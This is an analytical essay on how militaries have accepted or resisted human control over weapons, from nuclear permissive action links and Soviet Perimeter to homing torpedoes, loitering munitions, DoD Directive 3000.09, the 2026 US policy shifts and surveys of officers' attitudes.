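A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. The first models were electromechanical switches with a four-digit code, which soldiers operated by plugging in a portable controller. Some bombs could not take this switch, so engineers put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. They buried later models deep inside the weapon, where entering too many wrong codes disables the bomb until the factory rebuilds it.

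The push for these locks came from Congress and the weapons laboratories. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs. At one airfield the only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the trip, knew that Sandia had developed a coded switch for a different purpose and suggested using it to keep the bombs under American control.

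In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President John Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims for the locks: to stop a deranged individual, to satisfy the law on American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and to make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks could not fully achieve the last aim because a captor with enough time might get round them.

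An account reprinted by OpEdNews describes a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff found existing arrangements for custody and control satisfactory and argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. According to Stevens, the services insisted on changing the name "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link."

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, explained their concern to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) in a closed hearing that September. He accepted that the locks were useful in some places, but opposed hurrying them onto weapons that only Americans held. He warned that nuclear war would make communications unreliable, and that American troops could be "disarmed, in effect," if an explosion destroyed the headquarters with the codes.

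He had grounds for concern, because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records Wiesner mentioning a four-hour communication delay, though censors have removed the location. Stevens reports that the locks' batteries and chargers proved unreliable in Europe, and that the engineers who went to fix them met extreme resentment from the military.

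The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, agreed with Lemnitzer on this point. He had wanted locks to protect American weapons from unstable allies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt", but he thought the administration had gone too far by ordering them for weapons completely in American hands. Both men more readily accepted built-in limits on other people's use of a weapon than on their own side's.

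The Joint Chiefs reacted similarly during the Cuban missile crisis a month later. Kennedy wanted a new order to make sure that nobody fired nuclear missiles in reply to a Soviet reprisal without his knowledge. History News Network reports that the chiefs objected that a new order would compromise their standing instructions. They agreed that launches needed authorisation but thought they had already ensured this.

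Wiesner had offered a compromise in which the codes for the locks could be held at any level of command. In an emergency, headquarters could give them to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore the old state of readiness. Senior commanders could therefore release the locks, but the crew could not do so on its own. Locks also let commanders disperse weapons in a crisis, out of reach of a surprise attack, with less fear that someone would misuse them.

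Even so, installation was slow. During a 1974 confrontation between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many weapons still had no locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that the Strategic Air Command installed locks on its missiles as ordered but made them useless by setting the unlock codes to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this claim in 2014.

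The Navy avoided the locks for longer. Frankel found in 1990 that retired submarine commanders were "implacably opposed" to them, though some, if forced to choose, preferred a device that could destroy a missile after launch to a lock that could prevent them from firing. The Navy had practical reasons as well as pride, since submarines operate out of reach of foreign troops and may lose contact with headquarters. It relied on procedures involving much of the crew, and later added a control that needs a code from outside the submarine.

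The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021) reports that the United States keeps the codes for the bombs that remain in Europe, although allied aircraft would deliver some of them.

### Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system

Soviet planners feared that an American attack could kill their leaders before anyone ordered a reply. Their solution was Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman describes it with the help of Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it:

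1. In a crisis, the high command activates the system, which is not fully active in peacetime.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shock waves.
3. The system checks whether communications with the leadership still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the leadership is silent, a small crew in a deep bunker receives authority to act.
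5. The crew launches special rockets, which broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly over the country.

According to Hoffman, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. This is evidence that even a state expecting its own destruction did not want to fully automate a nuclear launch. But the evidence for the crew's role is weaker than the evidence that Perimeter exists. Some Soviet veterans described a system that sensors alone could trigger, and the Russian government has not published the design. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

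The crew's role may also have been narrow. The officers in the bunker would have been cut off from the country, with sensors indicating that it was under nuclear attack and instructions for how to respond. No one can know whether they would have refused, and designers had little reason to choose people who might.

Yarynich argued that the system made war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning of attack could wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow. On this view, Soviet leaders loosened control over the last stage of a war to keep more control over its beginning. The argument is plausible but holds only if the leaders trust the system and its sensors make no mistakes.

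### Torpedoes that came back

In September 1943, German submarines began using the T5 torpedo, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propellers. It could also home in on the submarine that fired it, so it did not arm until it had run about 400 metres, and crews had orders to dive to 60 metres and keep silent after firing. Some histories blame the T5 for the loss of two German submarines, U-377 and U-972, but no one survived from either, and later research credits British escorts with sinking U-377.

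The best-documented cases involve torpedoes without homing. The American submarines Tullibee and Tang sank in 1944 when their own torpedoes circled back and hit them. One man survived from the Tullibee and nine from the Tang, which lost 78.

After the war, American designers fitted homing torpedoes with a device that disarmed or stopped the weapon if it turned about 180 degrees from its launch course. A commander cannot override this limit in battle to hit a target behind him, but submariners had good reason to want it because it protected them from their own torpedoes. It may not have been enough to save USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with the loss of all 99 men aboard. The scientist John Craven believed that a torpedo had started up inside the submarine and that her captain turned her around to trigger the device, but the Navy's court of inquiry could not establish why she sank.

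Navies also restored some recall by trailing a thin wire behind the torpedo so the crew could steer it or shut it down. If the wire broke, the torpedo carried on by itself. But commanders did not always prefer the more controllable weapon. In 1982 the British submarine Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano with the Mark 8, an unguided torpedo designed in the 1920s, although she carried wire-guided Tigerfish torpedoes. Conqueror's captain doubted Tigerfish's reliability, and the Mark 8 had a bigger warhead.

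Navies responded to accidents with homing torpedoes by adding safety devices rather than abandoning the weapon. These devices protected the submarine that fired the torpedo, but not a neutral merchant ship whose propellers sounded like the target's.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could search for ships about 250 nautical miles away. At roughly 480 knots, the missile took about half an hour to get there. A ship moving at 30 knots could travel about 16 nautical miles in that time, so the missile flew a search pattern and used its own radar to find a target. The crew that launched it could not call it back or see what it had found.

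The U.S. Navy withdrew the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1990s without ever having fired it in combat, and converted missiles to attack targets on land. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) discusses officers' reluctance to fire it without good information about where the enemy was and which other ships were nearby. Because the missile could fly beyond the range of the Navy's sensors, it could have sunk a neutral ship or found no target at all.

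But the Navy had kept the missile throughout the 1980s despite these problems. Then the Soviet fleet ceased to be a likely enemy. The 1991 Gulf War also created demand for land-attack Tomahawks, of which American ships and submarines fired nearly 300. When China's navy grew, the United States bought long-range anti-ship missiles again, and one that can find its own way to a ship entered service on bombers in 2018. The changed threat best explains the withdrawal, though doubts about control made the missile easier to give up.

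### The QH-50 drone helicopter

The QH-50 was a small unmanned helicopter that American destroyers used in the 1960s to drop homing torpedoes on submarines beyond the range of their other weapons. One operator launched and landed it from the deck, and another inside the ship steered it to the target by radio. It was not autonomous, and in theory its crew had more control over it than anyone had over a missile in flight, because they could change its course, cancel the attack and bring it home.

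The Navy lost more than half of the roughly 750 drones it bought. Most losses came from electronic failures, since the drone had few backups and a single broken part could end the flight. The Navy gave up the drone around 1970 and turned to crewed helicopters, which could also search for submarines and rescue people.

Loss of control counted heavily against the QH-50, but it mainly harmed the drones themselves. Cost and competition for money during the Vietnam War also counted against the programme. Japan's navy flew the same drone into the 1970s with a much better record, which suggests that maintenance and training explain some of the American losses. If fewer drones had been lost, commanders would have had no reason to object to how the QH-50 was controlled.

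### Harpy and LOCAAS

Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone has been in use since the early 1990s. Just Security calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Its buyers include China, India, South Korea and Turkey, even though it chooses its own target and cannot be recalled.

The biggest dispute over the Harpy drone arose in 2004, when China sent some back to Israel for work. The United States objected because its rival's drones could threaten American and Taiwanese radars, not because the drones were autonomous.

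Buyers accepted the Harpy partly because it attacks a narrow class of target. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, and the user chooses where it searches. A later Israeli drone, the Harop, has a camera that lets an operator select targets and abort attacks. It can also attack targets that do not emit radar signals, so its sales are only partial evidence of demand for control.

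The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was supposed to find a wider range of targets. It was a small jet-powered munition that would search for about half an hour with a laser sensor, compare the shapes it detected with stored models of vehicles and missile launchers, and attack a match. The Air Force and Army supported it in the 1990s, but development ended in the mid-2000s and it never entered production.

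Public documents do not establish why LOCAAS was cancelled. Officers worried that it might mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and developers looked at adding a data link so that a person could approve the attack. The link would have raised the price of a weapon whose main selling point was its low price. LOCAAS also competed for money with other small munitions, including a glide bomb that flew to fixed coordinates and raised no such concerns. Doubts about control probably contributed to the cancellation, but partly because addressing them would have raised the price, so their effect is difficult to separate from that of cost.

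Britain's Brimstone missile is a clearer case in which the need for human control determined how a force used a weapon. The original version used radar to find armoured vehicles by itself after launch. The Royal Air Force could not use this version in Afghanistan, where rules of engagement required a person to guide the attack, so in 2008 it began adding laser guidance. The rules were meant largely to protect civilians, whose deaths undermined the campaign. Britain also faced an enemy without tanks, so it lost little by accepting the restriction.

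### Which kinds of control forces gave up

These weapons differ in which of the four abilities their users had.

| Weapon | Choosing the target | Limiting place and time | Recall | Foreseeing what it will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Yes, by coordinates | Yes | None | Good, through testing |
| Early homing torpedo | A suitable noise near the aiming point | By depth, course and range | None | Fair, with a risk to the submarine |
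| Anti-ship Tomahawk | A ship in a search area | By search pattern | None | Poor in crowded waters |
| QH-50 | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the radio worked | Poor, because of breakdowns |
| Harpy | Any radar in its search area | By area and flying time | None | Good for its behaviour, poor for which radar it hits |
| LOCAAS | A type of vehicle | By area and flying time | None as first designed | Unproven in combat |

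Forces gave up recall more readily than other forms of control. They kept ballistic missiles, torpedoes and the Harpy, none of which could be recalled, while the US Navy scrapped the QH-50, which offered the most recall. They also sometimes gave up choosing the individual target, if the class of target was narrow or the area contained little else.

In return they wanted a weapon that worked when ordered, behaved as it had in tests and did not come back at them. They resisted any device that might stop their own weapons, even for safety, unless someone on their side could override it. This supports the prediction that commanders will accept weapons without recall if they can foresee what the weapons will do, and counts against any version of the control argument that depends on recall.

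This list favours weapons that reached production, and LOCAAS is the only one on it that failed before being fielded. Officers may have rejected many proposals early, leaving little public record, so forces may be more cautious than the list suggests.

Scharre identifies two parts of control, prediction and correction. Missile forces accepted weapons they could not correct after launch partly because a missile that flies to fixed coordinates behaves simply and is easy to predict. A weapon that uses complex software to interpret its surroundings may allow neither prediction nor correction, whereas every weapon that forces kept allowed at least one.

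## What military directives and doctrine require

American policy on autonomous weapons requires some degree of both prediction and correction, the two parts of control that Scharre identifies, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The governing text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and binds every American service and command.

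### What the directive asks of a weapon

The directive's central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. A commander might therefore satisfy the clause by deciding when and where to release a weapon and letting it find the targets.

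US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does not require a "human in the loop", someone who must approve each attack, though many people believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the directive, and several pages explain how a service can obtain approval for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, quotes a statement at the release of the 2023 version that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

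Pentagon officials have encouraged the misunderstanding. In June 2026 one of them told Bloomberg News, in an article that NDTV carried, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may accurately describe current practice, but the department could change the practice without amending the directive.

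The clauses on testing concern how well a weapon's behaviour can be foreseen. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who respond with countermeasures such as jamming and decoys. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour and retest after software changes. Before a service fields a weapon that needs senior approval, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming gives some protection against a flaw shared by thousands of copies, but only after someone has noticed the flaw.

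The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" but does not define this with a number, whereas designers of nuclear weapons have a one-in-a-million limit. The directive gives a civilian official the job of overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous weapons but sets none itself.

Another clause requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. For example, if a commander gives a drone 30 minutes to search a valley, it must stop or get further input when the time runs out. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only stop. The limit guards against the weapon's errors but doesn't restrain the commander, who could have set it at three hours.

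The clause also does not forbid a drone from picking new targets after losing contact, if the commander intended it to. The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version has no such rule, though a drone that behaved this way would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval.

The clauses on operator controls read almost like a response to the switch that a Patriot crew misunderstood in 2003. Controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

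Recall gets the weakest protection. The directive requires weapons it calls "operator-supervised" to let a person end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but it doesn't require this of other autonomous weapons. The closest thing to a general rule is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, repeated in the directive, which requires AI to be "governable", so that people can disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. If this principle is taken literally, an AI-guided drone without a radio link would fail it once airborne. Officials could reply that withdrawing that model of drone from service would also be a kind of deactivation.

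### Senior review and its exceptions

A service that wants to develop an autonomous weapon needs approval from two civilians, the under secretaries for policy and for research, and one officer, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding it, the service needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research official. A substantial change to its software, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

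Whether a weapon goes through this review depends on how the service intends to use it.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a particular tank formation chosen by its operator | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Same drone, sent to attack any tank of one model in a valley | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a salvo of missiles | No |
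| Supervised gun that defends an unmanned ship against attacking drones | No |
| Jammer that finds and disables drones by itself without lethal force | No |
| Land mine | Outside the directive altogether |

The exemptions for defensive guns cover "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which a person may be too slow to approve each shot. This fits the prediction that forces loosen limits on weapons where those limits would hinder them most. A person must still supervise the gun, and it may engage only equipment, not people. But air-defence batteries like those that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 can fall within this exemption.

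Excluding mines is odd if the aim is control. The directive also excludes cyber weapons and software that is not part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, objects to the last exclusion. It argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters can shape many attacks without needing the review that one new drone would need.

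The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also shift during an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one as members of the original group. If it may, a semi-autonomous weapon would search for individual tanks much as an autonomous one does.

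In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries. The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to tell Congress. It does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing, operator controls or legal review, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still be tested, though rushed tests may be less thorough.

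The directive also requires regional commanders to get approval from the same senior officials before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. An officer who switches on a drone's unapproved autonomous mode breaks a standing order, but the mode will still work. Because this limit is an order from above the commander and is not built into the weapon, it works only if someone checks that commanders follow it.

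### Control, law and the drafters

An army that cared only about winning, and not about the laws of war, would still want most of the design requirements, such as realistic tests, readable controls and weapons that stop when their time limit expires. The directive's stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which matters to commanders as much as to lawyers.

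Other requirements are meant to keep the use of these weapons lawful. Lawyers must review each weapon before development and again before fielding, and anyone who authorises or operates one must follow the law of war, treaties and the rules of engagement. The limits on time and area also serve this purpose, since an attacker can hardly judge the danger to civilians without knowing where the weapon might go.

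The law sets the minimum protection for civilians, and any further protection from the control requirements depends on what the commander wants. Reviewers have to verify that a design accounts for risks to "non-targets", but in a way "consistent with commander and operator intent". Unintended engagements include civilian damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, but not deaths that the commander expects and the law permits.

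The drafters also accepted some risk to their own side. They wrote that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The policy therefore adopts the trade-off between control and military value that commanders face in theory, but it does not specify what level is acceptable.

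Civilians wrote most of these rules. The directive comes from the Pentagon's policy office, and the deputy secretaries who signed its two versions, Ashton Carter and Kathleen Hicks, were civilians. Scharre, a former Army Ranger who was by then a civilian official, led the working group that drafted the 2012 version. Horowitz, his co-author in 2015, later directed the office that handled the revision. People often cite Scharre and Horowitz on commanders' wish for control, but the two also shaped the main document cited as evidence of it.

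Officers take part in the directive's senior review. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs can block any weapon that goes through it, and a working group that assists the reviewers includes three Joint Staff directorates and the chairman's lawyer. Civilians may have written down what officers already wanted, since the directive's testing and safety clauses follow ordinary military engineering practice. The text doesn't show which side pressed for which clause.

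The directive's origins suggest that its drafters wanted to make autonomy acceptable rather than to stop it. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged the Pentagon a few months earlier to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two days before Carter signed the directive, too late to have prompted a document that had taken many months to draft. The review process gave developers a route to approval and officials an answer to campaigners. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a reprint of a Pentagon article, attributed the 2023 version to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and reported that the core of the directive had not changed.

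### NATO, Britain and China

The AI strategy that NATO members adopted in October 2021 lists "governability" among its six principles of responsible use. This principle requires AI to allow appropriate interaction between people and machines, and people must be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The wording closely follows the American principle of February 2020, so the allies' agreement is weak evidence that officers in 30 countries separately demanded control, though it shows that none of their governments objected to promising it.

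Britain uses stronger language. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". A weapon's lifecycle includes its design, testing and deployment, so the policy does not require a person to be involved at the moment of firing. British doctrine published in 2017 defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent. Nobody knew how to build a weapon that met that definition, so the government could truthfully promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

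China has used a narrow definition to similar effect. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, its government listed five features of the weapons that concerned it. They would be lethal, act throughout without human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things people had not expected. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely restrict armed forces. In 2021 China called more broadly for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time.

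In Chinese official writing, "controllable" can also describe technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, as in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, roughly "self-reliant and controllable". A Chinese official who promises controllable AI may therefore mean the state's control of its own supply as well as a soldier's control of a machine. These statements also address foreign governments and industry, and they reveal little about what Chinese officers want. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by the analyst Elsa Kania, describes Chinese military writers who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow.

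Governments' willingness to accept binding rules is a harder test of their commitment to control than their statements of principle. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, records that the United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("The killer robots are already here"), relayed a Guardian report that Britain also preferred a non-binding agreement and that China was among the states open to a new protocol.

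Britain publicly objects to weapons without human involvement but resists a law against them. It might see no need for a law because it trusts its commanders to insist on control, or it might want to keep its options open. China is open to a new protocol, which would restrict China little if it adopted China's definition.

### How American rules moved in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how forces decide what to attack, but did not announce it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. The doctrine also states that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

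The same document warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The sentence about complete autonomy is a forecast and does not authorise anyone to release such a weapon.

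Even so, the doctrine is a problem for the control argument. The Joint Staff, which speaks for the doctrine, is a largely military body, and its spokesperson attributed the changes to a process of several years that included exercises and war games. The doctrine is therefore closer to professional military opinion than the directive is. Its writers kept the usual concerns about control but expected speed to override them, much as Heins had argued as a student in 2018. The administration was pressing for faster adoption of AI at the time, which may have influenced the wording.

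On 5 June President Trump ordered the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definitions of these words correspond to some of the abilities that make up control:

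- Reliability and robustness, which mean performing as required in expected and unexpected conditions, support foresight.
- Steerability, the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives, resembles directing a weapon.
- Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is a broader form of recall.

The memorandum has no limits on time and area like those in the directive, and it never uses the phrase "human judgment." It orders the government to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without federal approval. That clause came four months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model in autonomous weapons. It protects commanders from limits that someone else controls, as one would expect of leaders who value control for themselves.

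Observers read the memorandum in opposite ways. EPIC, a privacy organisation, accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights while accelerating adoption, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious and custodial stance than the administration took in 2025. Both can be right, because the memorandum tightens the government's hold over AI systems and their suppliers while directing agencies to field the systems faster.

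Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. He first raised the risk that a hasty revision would pose to American servicemembers, allies and partners, and asked how the department would reduce that risk if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or restricted commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He was appealing to the Pentagon's interest in protecting its own troops, which the control argument relies on, but he evidently did not expect the Pentagon to act on that interest without pressure from Congress.

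The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons on 10 June, in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

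The draft is stricter than the directive on recall because it requires a way to intervene or terminate. This could rule out a drone like the Harpy if it applies to every weapon in flight, but it might require little more than an off switch at the launcher if it applies to the system as a whole. The draft would also write the review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change it alone, and create a database of failures and near misses. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The president's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that is supposed to check the weapons' performance.

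These provisions come mainly from a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and partly from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping human authority over lethal force. Reed is a former Army officer and Kelly a retired Navy captain, so the text reflects some military experience, though neither man has had to fight under the rules he proposed.

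The draft also contains a robotics command, similar to the autonomous warfare command that the Pentagon hopes to have operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Which text is in force

The deadline for the revised directive passed on 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and the January 2023 version stays in force until it is replaced. The department may have revised the directive without announcing it, since the public did not learn of April's targeting doctrine for about two months.

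The Senate's provisions are not law. Maggie Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that negotiators expected to release the final defence bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and she does not mention whether the rules on autonomous weapons had survived. If they fail, their sponsors will have another chance, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

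The Pentagon can also loosen its practices without changing the directive. In a September memorandum on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth told officials to reuse earlier test data and approvals, and to grant interim approvals when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. They should generally finish legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement. Many of these weapons defend bases against drones, a use the directive can already exempt from senior review.

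### Written rules and actual conduct

A published rule shows what an institution is prepared to defend in public. Published American policy on autonomous weapons has been steadier than policy on mines, which changed with the party in power. The core of the 2012 directive survived three changes of president before Trump ordered a revision. This suggests that control has had lasting support inside the Pentagon. But for most of those years the rules placed little burden on the services, which had few weapons that needed the review. The unpublished doctrine of April 2026 may be the better guide to what planners expect to do once that burden grows.

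Neither document can show how crews act under fire, or even whether officials follow the rules in peacetime. The directive requires weapons that use AI to comply with the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned actions were unfinished in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that the division responsible had filled three of its 10 posts, and that the council overseeing the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

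The auditors also questioned officials on 10 military AI projects, including some for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service. The 10 projects were a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the answers do not prove that anyone broke the directive.

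## Surveys and experiments with officers

When researchers question officers directly, the officers on average trust a machine more if a person keeps some control over it. This supports the premise of the control argument, but officers do not want maximum control, and other considerations matter to them at least as much as control does. The main studies also leave open whether officers would keep control if it meant losing to an enemy who had given it up.

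Few surveys or experiments with officers exist. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, still describe the evidence on how automated combat affects military personnel as limited.

### Ground controllers and drones

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) discuss their survey of about 450 Americans who direct air strikes from the ground or help to do so. Between 2014 and early 2015, they asked these controllers and observers whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone overhead in various situations. The respondents generally preferred the crewed aircraft, and Michael quotes the finding that they saw drones "as riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft".

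Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They could not determine how much confidence leads to trust, perhaps because few respondents had reached that level yet.

Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat were no more likely to prefer them. The average respondent had used drones for 20% of the strikes they controlled. Those with a higher share leaned slightly more towards drones, but if experience had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. Support for drones was twice as high among controllers who had more contact with drone crews, though that difference also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data only weakly support the effect of experience that Michael presents as a discovery.

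Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in the online security magazine War on the Rocks that the respondents may have known too little about drones to judge them. In the same magazine, a group that included senior Predator and Reaper pilots wrote that they could not reconcile the findings with the hundreds of engagements directed by controllers that they had taken part in. A reply from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) treated part of the distrust as an engineering problem, since drone pilots see the battlefield as if through a soda straw and better drones could widen the view.

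Pilots have a stake in whether soldiers trust them, but the survey's 450 respondents may not represent controllers in general, because Macdonald and Schneider used a snowball sample, in which respondents pass the questionnaire on to people they know. Opinions may also have changed since 2015.

The bigger problem for the control argument is that these drones had human pilots. A remote pilot can choose a target, stay within an area and call off an attack, much as a pilot in a cockpit can, as long as the radio link works. The controllers doubted a distant person as well as a machine. Macdonald and Schneider expected soldiers in contact with the enemy to be just as reluctant to delegate decisions to machines, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

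### Australian cadets and four kinds of robot

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The cadets rated their willingness to deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots at four levels of independence. The table shortens the wording given in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes in the autonomous weapon system discourse* (Galliott and Wyatt 2021).

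| What the robot can do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, unless a human operator controls it | 3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions, under human control | 6% |
| Decide how to use force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight | About 32% |
| Set and complete its own tasks in any environment, and learn from its mistakes | About 47% |

Galliott and Wyatt found that between 42% and 50% of cadets in each service were unwilling to deploy with the most independent robot, an average of about 47%. They conclude that a significant majority would refuse, but there is a majority only if it includes cadets who were unsure.

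The third robot would count as an autonomous weapon under the American definition, yet 51.7% of all cadets, and slightly under half of Army cadets, who would be closest to it on the ground, were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it. A person sets the area where this robot may fight, as the user of a Harpy does. The fourth robot has no limit on where it fights, chooses its own tasks and changes its behaviour as it learns. Because it removes three kinds of control at once, the cadets' answers can't show which loss worried them most.

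Recall is missing from these questions. In a further article on how design affects officers' perceptions, Galliott and Wyatt list five features that might help someone supervise a robot:

- finding out who authorised its actions
- receiving a description of what it plans to do
- knowing how much risk it will accept in choosing targets
- confirming that it has understood an order
- knowing how confident it is in its decisions

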